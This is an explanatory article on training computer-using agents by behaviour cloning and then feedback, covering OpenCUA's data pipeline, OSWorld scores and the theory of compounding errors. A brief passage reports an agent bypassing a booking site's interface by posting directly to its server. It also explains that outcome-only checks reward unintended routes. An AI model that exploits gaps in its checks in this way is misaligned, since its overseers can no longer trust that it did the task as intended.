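# Behaviour cloning from human demonstrations as the first stage of training computer-using agents, before optimisation by feedback

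## What is behaviour cloning, and why does feedback come after it?

Behaviour cloning trains a machine by imitation. Software records each situation a person faces during a task and the action they take, and a model then learns to predict the action from the situation. Researchers first used the method for driving and now use it to train computer-using agents, which are AI systems that operate a web browser or desktop on a user's behalf.

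Behaviour cloning is usually only the first stage of training these agents. In the second stage, the agent attempts tasks itself, and training strengthens behaviour that a human rater, a checking program or another model rated highly. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) describes this order as common, with many systems copying human demonstrations or scripted runs before moving to reinforcement learning.

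### The loop in which an agent works

A computer-using agent works in a repeating cycle, described in *Computer use is far from solved* (2026), a blog post by the start-up Steelman Labs, which works in the field. Software captures the screen, often with a text description of it. A large language model reasons over this input and outputs a command, such as a click on a button. The software executes the command, and the cycle begins again with the new screen. The cycle stops when the model outputs a command meaning "finished" or reaches its step limit.

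A user might give an agent the instruction "Renew the library book that is due on Friday". The first observation is the library's home page, and the agent clicks "My account". A login form appears, and the agent types the card number, then the password, and clicks "Sign in". The next page lists four loans with their due dates. The agent clicks "Renew" beside the one due on Friday, the page shows a new date, and the agent stops. The agent has taken six actions, made up of three clicks, two typed entries and a final "finished".

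The observation can be the page's text, its structure or a screenshot. The text is short but loses the layout. The structure is the tree of labelled elements from which a browser draws the page. It names every button, but on a real site it may have thousands of entries. A screenshot works for any program a person can see, but the model must work out where on the image to click. WebGPT, a research system from 2021, used text. According to OpenAI, the model received a question and a summary of the browser's state, and replied with commands to search, find a phrase in the page or quote a passage. Sumyk and Kosovan's agents work from screenshots and have four kinds of action: click, type, scroll and drag.

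Many recent agents can also run code, so they don't have to use a website the way a person does. Steelman Labs reports that when a test required a hotel booking, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 read the site's source code, found the address where the booking form sends its data, and sent the reservation there directly. No one would have demonstrated this method in a recording of ordinary browsing.

### What cloning maximises

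The policy is the trained model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given what the agent has seen so far. A demonstration is a recording of a person, or sometimes a stronger model, doing a task, stored as observations and the actions taken. A trajectory is one complete run at a task, whoever produced it, and its horizon is the number of steps it contains. The library task has a short horizon, but some of the tasks described below take an agent more than 300 steps.

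Write $s$ for the situation at one step, meaning the instruction together with what the agent has observed, and $a$ for the action the demonstrator took there. The policy is $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. Cloning looks for the $\theta$ that makes this sum as large as possible over the set $D$ of all recorded steps:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{(s,a)\in D} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

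Suppose the policy at first gives the click on "Renew" a probability of 0.2. That step contributes log 0.2, about −1.61. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the contribution rises to about −0.11. The probabilities of all possible actions must add up to 1, so the alternatives, such as clicking "Reserve", become less likely overall. Training uses the logarithm because the probability of reproducing a whole demonstration is the product of the probabilities at its steps, and logarithms turn a product into a sum. In language-model work, the same procedure is called supervised fine-tuning.

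The formula does not account for whether the book was renewed, so it gives a demonstrator's absent-minded click on the wrong tab the same weight as the click that completed the task.

Reinforcement learning puts the result back in. The reward is a number that scores what the agent did; in the simplest arrangement it arrives only at the end of a run, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Leaving aside a discount that Sumyk and Kosovan apply for longer runs, the quantity to maximise is the average reward:

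$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory and $R(\tau)$ is its reward. The subscript on $\mathbb{E}$ matters as much as the reward, because it means that the trajectories come from the policy itself. The agent therefore trains on situations that its own actions produced, whereas in cloning every situation comes from a human demonstration.

### The case for two stages

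Training doesn't start with reinforcement learning, even though it aims at the thing people care about, because it needs some successes to learn from. In its basic form, each update raises the log-probabilities of the actions in a run, the same quantities that cloning raises, in proportion to the run's reward. When every run scores 0, the update is 0 too, so even a thousand failed attempts leave the policy unchanged.

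Untrained agents almost always fail. If each of the six actions in the library task were a random pick from 20 plausible ones, the chance of getting all six right would be 1 in 64 million. A cloned policy that picks correctly nine times in ten, with each step independent of the others, succeeds in about 53% of runs, which gives reinforcement learning plenty of successes and failures to compare. For this purpose, cloning only has to produce an agent that succeeds now and then.

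The 64-million figure overstates the need for copying in agents built today. They start from language models whose training text already contained a great deal about websites and software, so their first attempts are far from random. How much copying they still need is an open question, and the answer depends on the starting model. The agents in Sumyk and Kosovan's experiments could already complete some tasks before reinforcement learning, so there were successes to reinforce. On OSWorld, a widely used set of desktop tasks, the best version of their method raised the success rate from 28.3% to 43.2%. On a set of Mac tasks, the rate rose from 8.4% to 20.3%.

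Stopping after behaviour cloning has several drawbacks. Copying does not aim at good results, as the formula shows, and it gives no particular reason to expect an agent much better than the people it copied. The agent may improve on them somewhat if they make different mistakes, because the most probable action at each step may be right even though every individual went wrong somewhere. But where most demonstrators use a slow method, the cloned policy will use it too. Small copying errors can also compound over a long task. Finally, recording a demonstration takes labour in proportion to its length, whereas a glance at the new due date is enough to confirm that a renewal worked.

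WebGPT is early evidence that feedback can make an agent better than the people whose demonstrations it learned from. OpenAI reports that after the feedback stage, evaluators preferred the best model's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. The margin is modest, and the comparison was of written answers to questions rather than of clicking and filling in forms.

### Three sources of feedback

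With human preferences, a person picks the better of two outputs, and a separate model usually learns to predict such choices so that it can replace the person during training. A programmed success check is a script that checks the computer's state after the run, for example whether the library's database holds a new due date. A learned judge is a model that uses evidence of the run to classify whether the agent completed the task. Sumyk and Kosovan's judge uses only the instruction and the final screenshot.

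Each kind of feedback is an imperfect stand-in for what the user wanted. Programmed checks are reliable where someone can write them, but Sumyk and Kosovan say they use a judge because desktop programs rarely expose a clear signal of completion. A judge makes mistakes, and they consider false approvals the more harmful kind because these reward failed runs and so reinforce the wrong behaviour. A check on the final state ignores how the agent got there. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that an agent in OSWorld is not penalised for reaching the target state through unexpected or unintended actions. The hotel booking sent straight to the server would pass such a check. An agent trained with this kind of feedback therefore has no incentive to keep the working habits of the people it first copied, whether those habits were good or bad.

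### From a van to the desktop

Behaviour cloning predates the web. In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a small neural network that learned to steer a van by matching camera images to the steering direction a good driver would choose. In *World of Bits* (2017), Shi, Karpathy and colleagues applied cloning to web pages, using recordings of crowdworkers' mouse and keyboard actions as demonstrations, and also used reinforcement learning. In 2021, WebGPT combined cloning with training on human preferences. From 2025, research groups and companies released open desktop agents, including UI-TARS and OpenCUA, which outsiders could run and train further.

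### How good the agents are in late 2026

How well computer-using agents perform depends heavily on the length of the task and on whether nearly finishing it counts. On short tasks, the best agents now score close to the maximum on the main test, OSWorld. The original version consists of small desktop jobs that take a person about two minutes. In its first results, as reported by Steel.dev, a site that collects agent scores, humans scored 72.36% and the best model scored 12.24%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists scores on a later version with standardised runs, where by August 2026 the top system had reached 90.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 86.0%. Both scores are above the human one, but the comparison is loose because the maintainers have kept revising the task instructions.

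XLANG Lab had already published a much harder successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), in June of that year. The median of its 108 tasks takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent must file an expense claim by following a tutorial, using an old reimbursement portal, finding the right amount in messy receipts, and tracing the order through email and a bank account. It must also respond to a message that arrives halfway through and ask the user about an inconsistency. The strongest agent in the paper, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks. The same model had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified.

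The new test has two kinds of score. A script checks each task at about 27 points on average. Epoch AI explains that full completion requires a task to pass every check, while the partial score is the average share of checks passed. Laboratories' release pages tend to lead with the partial score. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a model released in November 2026, gives 89.3% on the newest version of the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a release page from September, gives 72.6% on an earlier version. Readers have to look elsewhere for full-completion scores, for instance to the software company Vellum, which reproduced Anthropic's figures for older models.

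| Agent | Version of the test | Partial score | Full completion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.0, June 2026 | 54.8% | 20.6% | *OSWorld 2.0* |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.0, August 2026 | 72.9% | 36.1% | Vellum |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.0, August 2026 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Vellum |
| Simular Sai | 2.0 | 73.0% | 28.25% | Steel.dev |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.0, August 2026, offline tasks | 72.6% | not given | OpenAI |
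| GPT-6 Astra | 2.1, offline tasks | 79.5% | not given | Anthropic |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.1, offline tasks | 81.5% | not given | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.1, offline tasks | 83.5% | not given | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.1, offline tasks | 89.3% | not given | Anthropic |

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both score six or seven points higher on version 2.1 than on version 2.0, so only part of the rise from 77.9% to 89.3% is progress. In a like-for-like comparison, Fable 5.2 leads its predecessor by 5.8 points. Steel.dev notes that Anthropic's runs on version 2.0 also used modified tasks and grading, so they are not closely comparable with the other rows for that version.

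If an agent passed each of 27 checks independently with a probability of 77.9%, it would complete about one task in a thousand. Fable 5.1 completed 41.7%, so its failures must cluster, with many tasks finished outright and others going badly wrong. Simular Sai matches Fable 5 almost exactly on partial score but completes noticeably fewer tasks, which is a good reason to distrust partial scores as a guide to whether an agent will complete a whole task.

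Sources disagree about what holds agents back. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, the agents it tested handled individual clicks and code well but lost track of the task. They dropped stated constraints, missed messages that arrived midway and guessed when they should have asked, and they spent under 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own errors. Steelman Labs argues that the main problem is how badly agents operate interfaces, and that this is why they resort to code. The company is developing a product to do the clicking, so it has an interest in that diagnosis. Its examples do show agents bypassing the interface, but they fit either explanation, since sending a booking directly may be quicker.

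Results on other tests are consistent with the lower scores. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that OpenAI's November model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work. GPT-6 Astra had scored 59.3%, so the new model should have scored about 64.5% if the set-up was the same. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Not all of the tasks involve operating an interface, but none of the models met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee.

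Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of this ability comes from copying people. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to research on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, but does not say how much each contributed. A high score from such a model is therefore weak evidence for or against the value of the cloning stage. Experiments that vary the training, with published details of how it was done, are more useful.

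## How are human demonstrations recorded and turned into a policy?

Few companies publish how they record people using computers or what they do with the recordings. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) released its recording tool, training method and models, along with over half of the recordings used to train its main models. The public dataset, AgentNet, holds 22,625 demonstrations averaging 18.6 steps each. About 12,000 come from Windows, 5,000 from macOS and 5,000 from Ubuntu, a version of Linux.

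Before an agent can learn from a recording, software must merge the raw events into actions and pair each action with a screenshot. Another model then writes a reason for each action, and the agent learns to produce both the reason and the action.

### Recording people at their computers

Annotators installed AgentNet Tool on their own computers. While they worked, it recorded video of the screen, mouse and keyboard input, and the accessibility tree, which is the operating system's description of on-screen elements for screen readers. Each annotator then checked the recording, wrote down what the task was and uploaded both. XLANG Lab, a research group in Hong Kong, gives example tasks on its project page, including buying a Kindle book on Amazon and calculating the average and standard deviation of some scores in a Google spreadsheet.

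The 634 annotators were students, workers from the crowdsourcing site Prolific and staff of four annotation companies. They chose their own tasks using a list of about 200 applications and websites, because not everyone knows every professional program. Wang and colleagues asked for tasks of more than 15 steps and rejected any with fewer than five. Annotators completed about ten tasks an hour. The annotation took six months and cost about $20,000, or roughly 90 cents a recording.

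The OpenCUA team accepted recordings with mistakes in them and dealt with the mistakes during processing, because a flawless recording never shows anyone noticing a mistake and correcting it. Earlier projects had wanted clean demonstrations. *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (Li, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the annotators of AndroidControl, a Google dataset of phone tasks, were told to avoid unnecessary actions.

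A tool that logs every keystroke will also log passwords. OpenCUA's annotators signed a consent form that prohibited recording private information, and their data stayed on their computers until they had reviewed it and chosen to upload it. Team members and OpenAI's GPT-4o then checked each task, and the team rejected any that contained private information. GPT-4o sometimes flagged tasks by mistake, for instance because of an empty password box. Asking for consent also affects who appears in the data, since some people decline once they understand the risks.

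In April 2026, Roytburg (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Meta was installing software on US employees' computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that staff could not opt out at first and that more than 1,800 of them signed a petition against the programme. *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026) reports that Meta paused it in June after sensitive data became visible across the company. The programme was still suspended in September, and Meta has not said whether it trained any model on the data.

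### From raw events to state-action pairs

One task can produce thousands of raw events. A recorder may log the cursor's position many times a second, and it logs the press and release of each key separately. The recorder in *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026), which covers blind and low-vision computer users, records fewer events by logging cursor movement only about twice a second. For each mouse press, it stores the time, the cursor's position, the window and the element under the cursor.

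Action reduction merges these events into the few actions that matter. Under OpenCUA's rules, the mouse movements before a click become part of the click. Scrolling in one direction becomes a single scroll with the total distance. Consecutive key presses become a typed string, and a combination such as Ctrl and C becomes one hotkey.

State-action matching then pairs each action with a video frame from just before it. In the frame at the moment of a click, the cursor is already on the button, so a model could learn to click wherever the cursor is and do very well on the recordings without reading the page. That habit would be useless when the agent worked alone, because the cursor would be wherever its last action had left it. Wang and colleagues therefore go back to the start of the mouse movement, then search backwards from there for the last frame that looks different.

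Suppose someone is renewing the library book due on Friday, and the recording starts at a long list of loans on a 1920-by-1080-pixel screen. The person presses Ctrl+F to open the browser's search box, types "friday", and clicks "Renew" beside the highlighted loan.

| Time (seconds) | Raw events | Frame kept | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.2 | Ctrl down, F down, F up, Ctrl up | List of loans | hotkey(ctrl, f) |
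| 0.9–2.3 | Press and release of six letter keys (12 events) | List with an empty search box | write("friday") |
| 3.0–3.9 | 40 cursor positions, then left button down and up at pixel (1180, 412) | Friday's loan highlighted, cursor still far from "Renew" | click(0.615, 0.381) |
| After 3.9 | None | Page with the new due date | terminate(success) |

The 58 raw events have become three actions and a stop. The click's coordinates are now fractions of the screen's width and height, so recordings from screens of different sizes can share one format. The software adds the last row, a final frame and a "terminate" action, so that the agent can learn when to stop. The recording has no such action because people just stop when they have finished.

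This processing discards most of the video. Nayak, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *CUA-Suite* that the discarded frames matter because they show how the screen responds between actions and how the cursor slows as it nears a target. Their dataset keeps about 55 hours of continuous video at 30 frames a second, covering roughly 10,000 tasks in 87 professional applications. They leave the comparison between training on video and on screenshots to future work, so their results do not show whether the extra frames produce a better agent.

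### Choosing the set of actions

The table above uses ordinary mouse and keyboard actions. Designers can instead define a small set of text commands, as in WebGPT. A language model can write these commands easily, but they cover only the actions their designers thought of, and the people giving demonstrations have to use a special interface.

AndroidControl's actions apply to elements on the phone's screen, so a click, for example, lands on the centre of the chosen element. The agent reads a text list of the elements and their positions, then gives the coordinates of the one it selects. It can take these coordinates from the list instead of working them out from an image. Screens in the dataset average about 200 elements, and Li and colleagues shorten the list by keeping mainly those with a text description. The approach depends on the program describing its elements properly. Nayak and colleagues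 report that, on desktops, accessibility trees are often noisy or incomplete, and methods that read a page's structure can miss controls that a program draws for itself.

OpenCUA's agents use the same mouse and keyboard actions as people, written as commands for PyAutoGUI, a Python library that controls both devices. This lets annotators work normally and lets the agent operate any program that a person can see and use. Clicks make up about 60% of the recorded actions on each of the three operating systems.

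The drawback is that the agent has to work out where on the screen to act. Nayak and colleagues had human judges check 576 actions that OpenCUA-32B predicted for tasks in professional software. The model chose the right kind of action 85.9% of the time, but when the action needed a location, it found the right one only 52.4% of the time. Overall, 57.6% of its steps were correct. Recordings can also be used to train models separately to find the element that an instruction refers to. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* describes a dataset for this purpose, with 56,000 screenshots from expert demonstrations in which annotators labelled 3.56 million on-screen elements.

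### Why the recordings needed written reasons

Behaviour cloning on the state-action pairs worked poorly at first. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on about 27,000 demonstrations, and it completed 4.4% of OSWorld tasks. Adding more recordings brought little improvement. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a larger general-purpose model, scored about the same without this training.

A screenshot-action pair records where the person clicked but not why. A click at (0.615, 0.381) renews the right book only because the button beside Friday's loan is there, and on another day that button will be somewhere else. A model might learn this connection from enough examples. The OpenCUA team instead had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write the connection down, dividing the work into three jobs.

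As the generator, Claude writes the reasoning for a step. It receives the task, the earlier actions, the screenshots and the action the person took. A red marker shows where the person clicked, and an enlarged crop shows the area around the click. As the reflector, Claude compares the screen before and after each action and judges whether the step was correct and necessary. As the summariser, it rewrites the annotator's description of the task more precisely and scores the whole recording for efficiency, difficulty and how well it matches the goal.

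The reflector in OpenCUA makes imperfect recordings usable. Suppose the library user clicks "Reserve" by mistake, goes back, and then clicks "Renew". Plain cloning would teach the agent all three actions with equal weight. In OpenCUA, the reflector marks the first click as wrong, and training skips it as a target but keeps it in the history that the agent sees at the next step. At that step, the agent is trained to go back, and the written reasoning can include the fact that the last action opened the wrong page. If the reflector detects the mistake, the agent can learn how to recover from it without being trained to make it.

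In a finished training example, the input contains the task, short descriptions of the earlier actions and three screenshots. The output is the reasoning, a one-line description of the action and the PyAutoGUI command. In one published example, the task is to look up a word on Wikipedia and add the description to a document as a footnote. The search page still shows an old query, "gpt". The reasoning includes the fact that the word is already on the clipboard, a list of the remaining steps and the decision to click the search box. The command for that click follows.

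This format is how a language model becomes a policy. The model gives a probability to each successive piece of text, and multiplying the probabilities for a command gives the probability of the action. With a written reason $r$ before the action $a$, each step's contribution to the cloning sum becomes:

$$\log \pi_\theta(r, a \mid s) = \log \pi_\theta(r \mid s) + \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s, r)$$

The first term trains the model to write a reason that suits the situation $s$, and the second trains it to choose an action that follows from that reason.

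Claude already knows the action when it writes the reasons, so it is explaining someone else's choice and may get the motive wrong. AndroidControl's annotators typed a short description of each action before taking it. These descriptions are the annotators' own accounts, but typing them slows the work down, whereas Claude's text cost about 60 cents a task. An agent trained on Claude's text still learns its clicks from people, but most of what it copies is Claude's reasoning. Nayak and colleagues, who used the same method with a newer Claude model, got an average of 497 words per step.

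The full recipe raised the OSWorld score from 4.4% to 18.5%. The written reasons may not account for all of the gain, because the recipe also included a longer history and a mixture of general training data. Narrower experiments on the same 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2-VL-7B, give a better idea of what each part contributed.

| What varied | Version | Success on OSWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Style of reasoning | Shorter, from an earlier method | 11.5% |
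| | Longer, with reflection on errors | 15.3% |
| Formats in training | Reason and action | 13.1% |
| | Mixture of three formats | 18.5% |
| Format when running | Action only | 16.9% |
| | Reason and action | 18.5% |
| | Screen description, reason and action | 17.6% |

The mixture combines the formats in the last three rows. Training on all three beat training on reason and action alone, even though the agent used only the reason-and-action format when it ran. Wang and colleagues suggest that each format teaches a different link between what is on the screen, the plan and the action. The differences between the formats used at run time are too small to mean much, because three identical runs of another model, OpenCUA-7B, ranged from 23.1% to 26.2%. The gain from reflection, 3.8 points, is only slightly larger than that spread.

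Larger models did much better on OSWorld-Verified. With up to 100 steps per task, OpenCUA-7B completed 26.6% of tasks, OpenCUA-32B 34.8% and OpenCUA-72B 45.0%. The model that OpenCUA-72B was built from had scored 5.0%. None of the three was trained with reinforcement learning, so supervised training alone can greatly improve an agent. Besides human demonstrations, OpenCUA-72B learned from 8,000 runs by other models, and general material such as mathematics and questions about images made up 60% of OpenCUA-7B's training mixture.

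### How far more recordings help

Adding more demonstrations improved performance once they included reasoning. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 9.8% on OSWorld after training on 7,000 Ubuntu demonstrations, and 18.5% after training on 10,000 from Ubuntu and 17,000 from Windows and macOS, even though OSWorld runs on Ubuntu.

Wang and colleagues also varied the two sources separately and averaged the results over three tests. Going from 3,000 to 10,000 Ubuntu demonstrations raised the average score by 72%, and going from 3,000 to 14,000 Windows and macOS demonstrations raised it by 125%. These are gains of about 37% and 44% per doubling of the data. The agents did best on systems like those they were trained on. Ubuntu recordings helped more on OSWorld, and Windows and macOS recordings helped more on the other two tests.

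To build AndroidControl, Li and colleagues collected 15,283 demonstrations in 833 phone apps. They fine-tuned PaLM 2S, a Google language model, on subsets of 5 to 13,604 demonstrations and compared its performance on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. They measured step accuracy, the share of recorded steps where the model's predicted action matched the person's or was equivalent to it. In an easier version of the test, the model also received the annotator's description of the next step, such as "set the hours to 6". The "familiar" tasks in the table below were drawn at random from the same pool as the training data.

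| Demonstrations | Task only: familiar | Task only: new apps | Next step described: familiar | Next step described: new apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 57.6% | 51.1% | 72.3% | 71.0% |
| 10,000 | 69.6% | 57.7% | 81.9% | 76.3% |
| 13,604 | 70.8% | 58.5% | 83.2% | 78.5% |

When the model was given only the task, ten times as many demonstrations added 12 points on familiar tasks but less than 7 in new apps. When the next step was also described, its performance dropped much less in new apps. The ability to carry out a described step seems to transfer fairly well to unfamiliar apps, but the ability to choose the next step does not.

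One wrong step can ruin a task, so an agent needs very high accuracy at each step to complete tasks reliably. If steps succeed independently, completing 95% of five-step tasks requires about 99% accuracy per step. By extending their trend lines, Li and colleagues estimated that this would take 2 million demonstrations for familiar tasks and 150 million for unfamiliar ones. They concluded that behaviour cloning alone might not be enough for the latter.

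At OpenCUA's price of 90 cents a recording, 2 million demonstrations would cost about $1.8 million, which a large company could easily afford, and 150 million would cost about $135 million. Both estimates are weak because they extend the trend lines to about 150 and 11,000 times the data used in the experiment, and a straight line of this kind would eventually pass 100%. They also assume that an agent never recovers from a mistake, and they rest on one older model that read text descriptions of the screen, not screenshots. The finding that accuracy grows more slowly on unfamiliar tasks is more likely to hold. According to *HyMobileAgent* (2026), developers have since moved from manual annotation towards mixed sources of data that software can check.

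### Predicting steps and completing tasks

Step accuracy is easy to measure because nobody has to run the agent on a real computer. Wang and colleagues measured it on AgentNetBench, their set of 100 recorded tasks held back from training, and compared it with actual task success. They listed several acceptable actions for each step, since there is often more than one good way to proceed. The table shows both measures, with task success taken from OSWorld-Verified with a limit of 15 steps.

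| Model | Recorded steps predicted correctly | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA-32B | 79.1% | 29.7% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 75.2% | 24.3% |
| OpenAI's computer-using agent (2025) | 73.1% | 26.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.8% | 3.0% |

OpenCUA-32B's step accuracy is 12 points higher than Qwen2.5-VL-72B's, while its task success rate is nearly seven times as high. A model may get two in three steps right on recordings and still complete hardly any tasks.

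The ranking also differs between the two measures. OpenAI's agent predicted fewer steps correctly than OpenCUA-7B but completed more tasks. Part of the reason is that AgentNetBench resembles OpenCUA's training data. Another likely reason is that OpenAI's agent ended the task at exactly the right step more often, 80.0% of the time against 44.3% for OpenCUA-7B. Stopping is only one action per task, so it barely affects the average over all steps, but an agent that stops too early or too late can fail a task it otherwise did correctly.

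A test on recordings is easier than real work in one way, because the model sees the history of a person doing the task properly before each prediction, so its own errors never change what it sees next. In real runs, Wang and colleagues found agents repeating a click that had no effect, sometimes until they ran out of steps. Real work can be easier in other ways, because an agent may correct a mistake or succeed by a route that the scorers did not list.

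Single-attempt success rates also don't show how much a model's results vary between attempts. OpenCUA-Qwen2-7B, one of the smaller models, completed 18.4% of OSWorld tasks in one attempt of up to 50 steps, but completed 39.2% at least once in 16 attempts. The gap was almost as wide without deliberate randomness in the model's choices, because small differences on the screen, such as the date, could lead it to act differently. To reopen a closed browser tab, for example, it sometimes used a keyboard shortcut and sometimes searched the history menu, which takes many more steps and gives it more chances to fail.

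If the model had an 18.4% chance of success on every task, 16 independent attempts would produce at least one success on about 96% of tasks. The actual figure was 39.2%, so the model's chance of success must vary greatly between tasks. It solved some tasks occasionally, and reinforcement learning can build on those successes, but it failed all 16 attempts on the other 61% of tasks.

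## Why do small copying errors grow over a long task?

A cloned agent trains on situations that people reached, then works in situations that it reaches itself. The two match until the agent's first mistake, after which they can diverge. Researchers call this difference covariate shift. If unfamiliar situations cause further mistakes, the loss grows faster than the length of the task.

### One wrong click

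Suppose the library agent has reached the list of loans. It should click "Renew" beside the book due on Friday, but it clicks the book's title, a few pixels away. The site opens the book's catalogue page, which has a large "Reserve" button. If every demonstrator went straight from the list to "Renew", no recording contains this page. The agent's history is unfamiliar too, because it now includes a click that no demonstrator made.

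The model still gives every possible action a probability, but its training never fitted those probabilities to this page. "Reserve" may get the highest probability because it resembles the button in the recordings. If the agent clicks it, a reservation is added to the account, the loan is still due on Friday, and the next screen is even less like the training data.

Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that a policy's actions influence the inputs it receives later, which breaks the usual assumption that training and test examples come independently from the same source. Most supervised learning doesn't have this problem. If a program that reads handwritten postcodes gets one digit wrong, the mistake doesn't change the next envelope.

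Xu, Li and Yu (2019), in *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning*, put a limit on how far the situations can drift. Let $\bar\epsilon$ be the average disagreement between the agent's and the demonstrator's action probabilities, measured on the demonstrator's situations. Their analysis uses a discount $\gamma$, a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight, so that $1/(1-\gamma)$ acts as the horizon. The difference between the situations the two of them visit is then at most:

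$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\bar\epsilon$$

The difference between the situations the agent and the demonstrator visit ranges from 0, when they visit the same situations equally often, to 1, when they have none in common. If their actions disagree 1% of the time, this difference can reach 0.19 with an effective horizon of 20 steps ($\gamma = 0.95$) and 0.99 with an effective horizon of 100 steps. These are worst cases, and an agent that recovers from its errors will drift less.

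### The quadratic bound

The classical result turns this drift into a loss. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance that the agent picks a different action from the demonstrator in a situation the demonstrator reached, and let $T$ be the horizon. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short version of the argument. The agent makes its first mistake at step $t$ if it gets the first $t-1$ steps right and then errs, which has probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$. If it is completely lost from then on, it loses that step and all the later ones, $T-t+1$ in total. Adding up the possibilities gives the average number of lost steps:

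$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \;=\; T-\frac{(1-\epsilon)\left(1-(1-\epsilon)^{T}\right)}{\epsilon}$$

When $\epsilon T$ is small, this is close to $\epsilon T^2/2$. One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to make the first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that mistake can ruin. The table compares this case, at an error rate of 1%, with one where each mistake ruins only the step where it occurs.

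| Steps in the task | Steps lost if one mistake ruins the rest | Steps lost if each mistake costs one step | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 94% |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 40 | 7.2 | 0.4 | 67% |
| 300 | 206 | 3.0 | 5% |

Lengthening a task from 20 to 40 steps doubles the loss in the mild case and multiplies it by 3.7 in the severe case. The growth slows on very long tasks because an agent cannot lose more steps than the task has.

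The theorem covers any task in which the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, and it caps the extra loss from cloning at $\epsilon T^2$. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that no general bound can grow more slowly, because the loss is quadratic on some problems. They cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from its own previous answer. The formula for the average number of errors matches a process in which one slip makes all the later answers wrong until another slip happens to correct them. Even with these corrections, a 1% chance of a slip at each step leads to an average of 6.4 wrong answers out of 40.

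The worked example assumes a constant error rate and no recovery, and computer tasks differ on both points. A user can easily undo many wrong clicks with the "Back" button, but can't easily undo sending an email or paying a bill. Ross and colleagues account for this by defining $u$ as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. The cap on the extra cost then becomes $uT\epsilon$. If the demonstrator can always recover from a wrong click with at most two steps of added cost, a 1% error rate adds at most 0.8 steps to the cost of a 40-step task.

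In this second formula, however, $\epsilon$ is the error rate in situations that the agent reaches itself. Recordings of demonstrators do not measure that rate, and cloning does not directly reduce it. A "Back" button, for example, helps only if the agent has learned when to press it.

### When length stops mattering

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that, under certain conditions, cloning errors do not grow quadratically with the length of the task. They count mistakes per run instead of per step. Quadratic growth had long looked like a basic weakness of cloning.

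Let $p$ be the chance that the agent disagrees with the demonstrator at least once during a run. This chance is the same whether the agent or the demonstrator is in control, because the two runs are identical until the first disagreement. Even if the agent earns nothing on every run with a disagreement, its average reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most $Rp$, where $R$ is the largest total reward a run can earn. This bound already covers the worst outcome after the first disagreement, so covariate shift does not change it.

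It remains to make $p$ small. Because the cloning sum measures how probable each whole demonstration is, training fits whole runs, and each demonstration counts as one example of a run, however long it is. Suppose the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, and the model chooses from a set $\Pi$ of possible policies that includes the demonstrator's. After $n$ demonstrations, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss is at most:

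$$\frac{8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The formula does not include the horizon, which is the number of steps in the task. With a million possible policies and 95% confidence, about 1,400 demonstrations guarantee a loss of at most a tenth of the total reward, whether the task has 20 steps or 2,000. A neural network can represent far more than a million policies, so the formula is useful for understanding how the loss scales, but not for predicting an actual agent's score.

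The two results are consistent because the older calculation keeps the error rate per step at 1% as the task gets longer, while Foster and colleagues keep the number of demonstrations fixed, and longer demonstrations contain more steps to learn from. For 90% of runs to match the demonstrator throughout, the agent's error rate per step must be at most about 0.53% over 20 steps and 0.053% over 200. Under their conditions, the same number of demonstrations is enough to reach either rate. An agent whose error rate stays at 1% has only a 5% chance of getting through 300 steps without a mistake.

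How the loss grows also depends on how the task is scored and on whether the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as a language model does.

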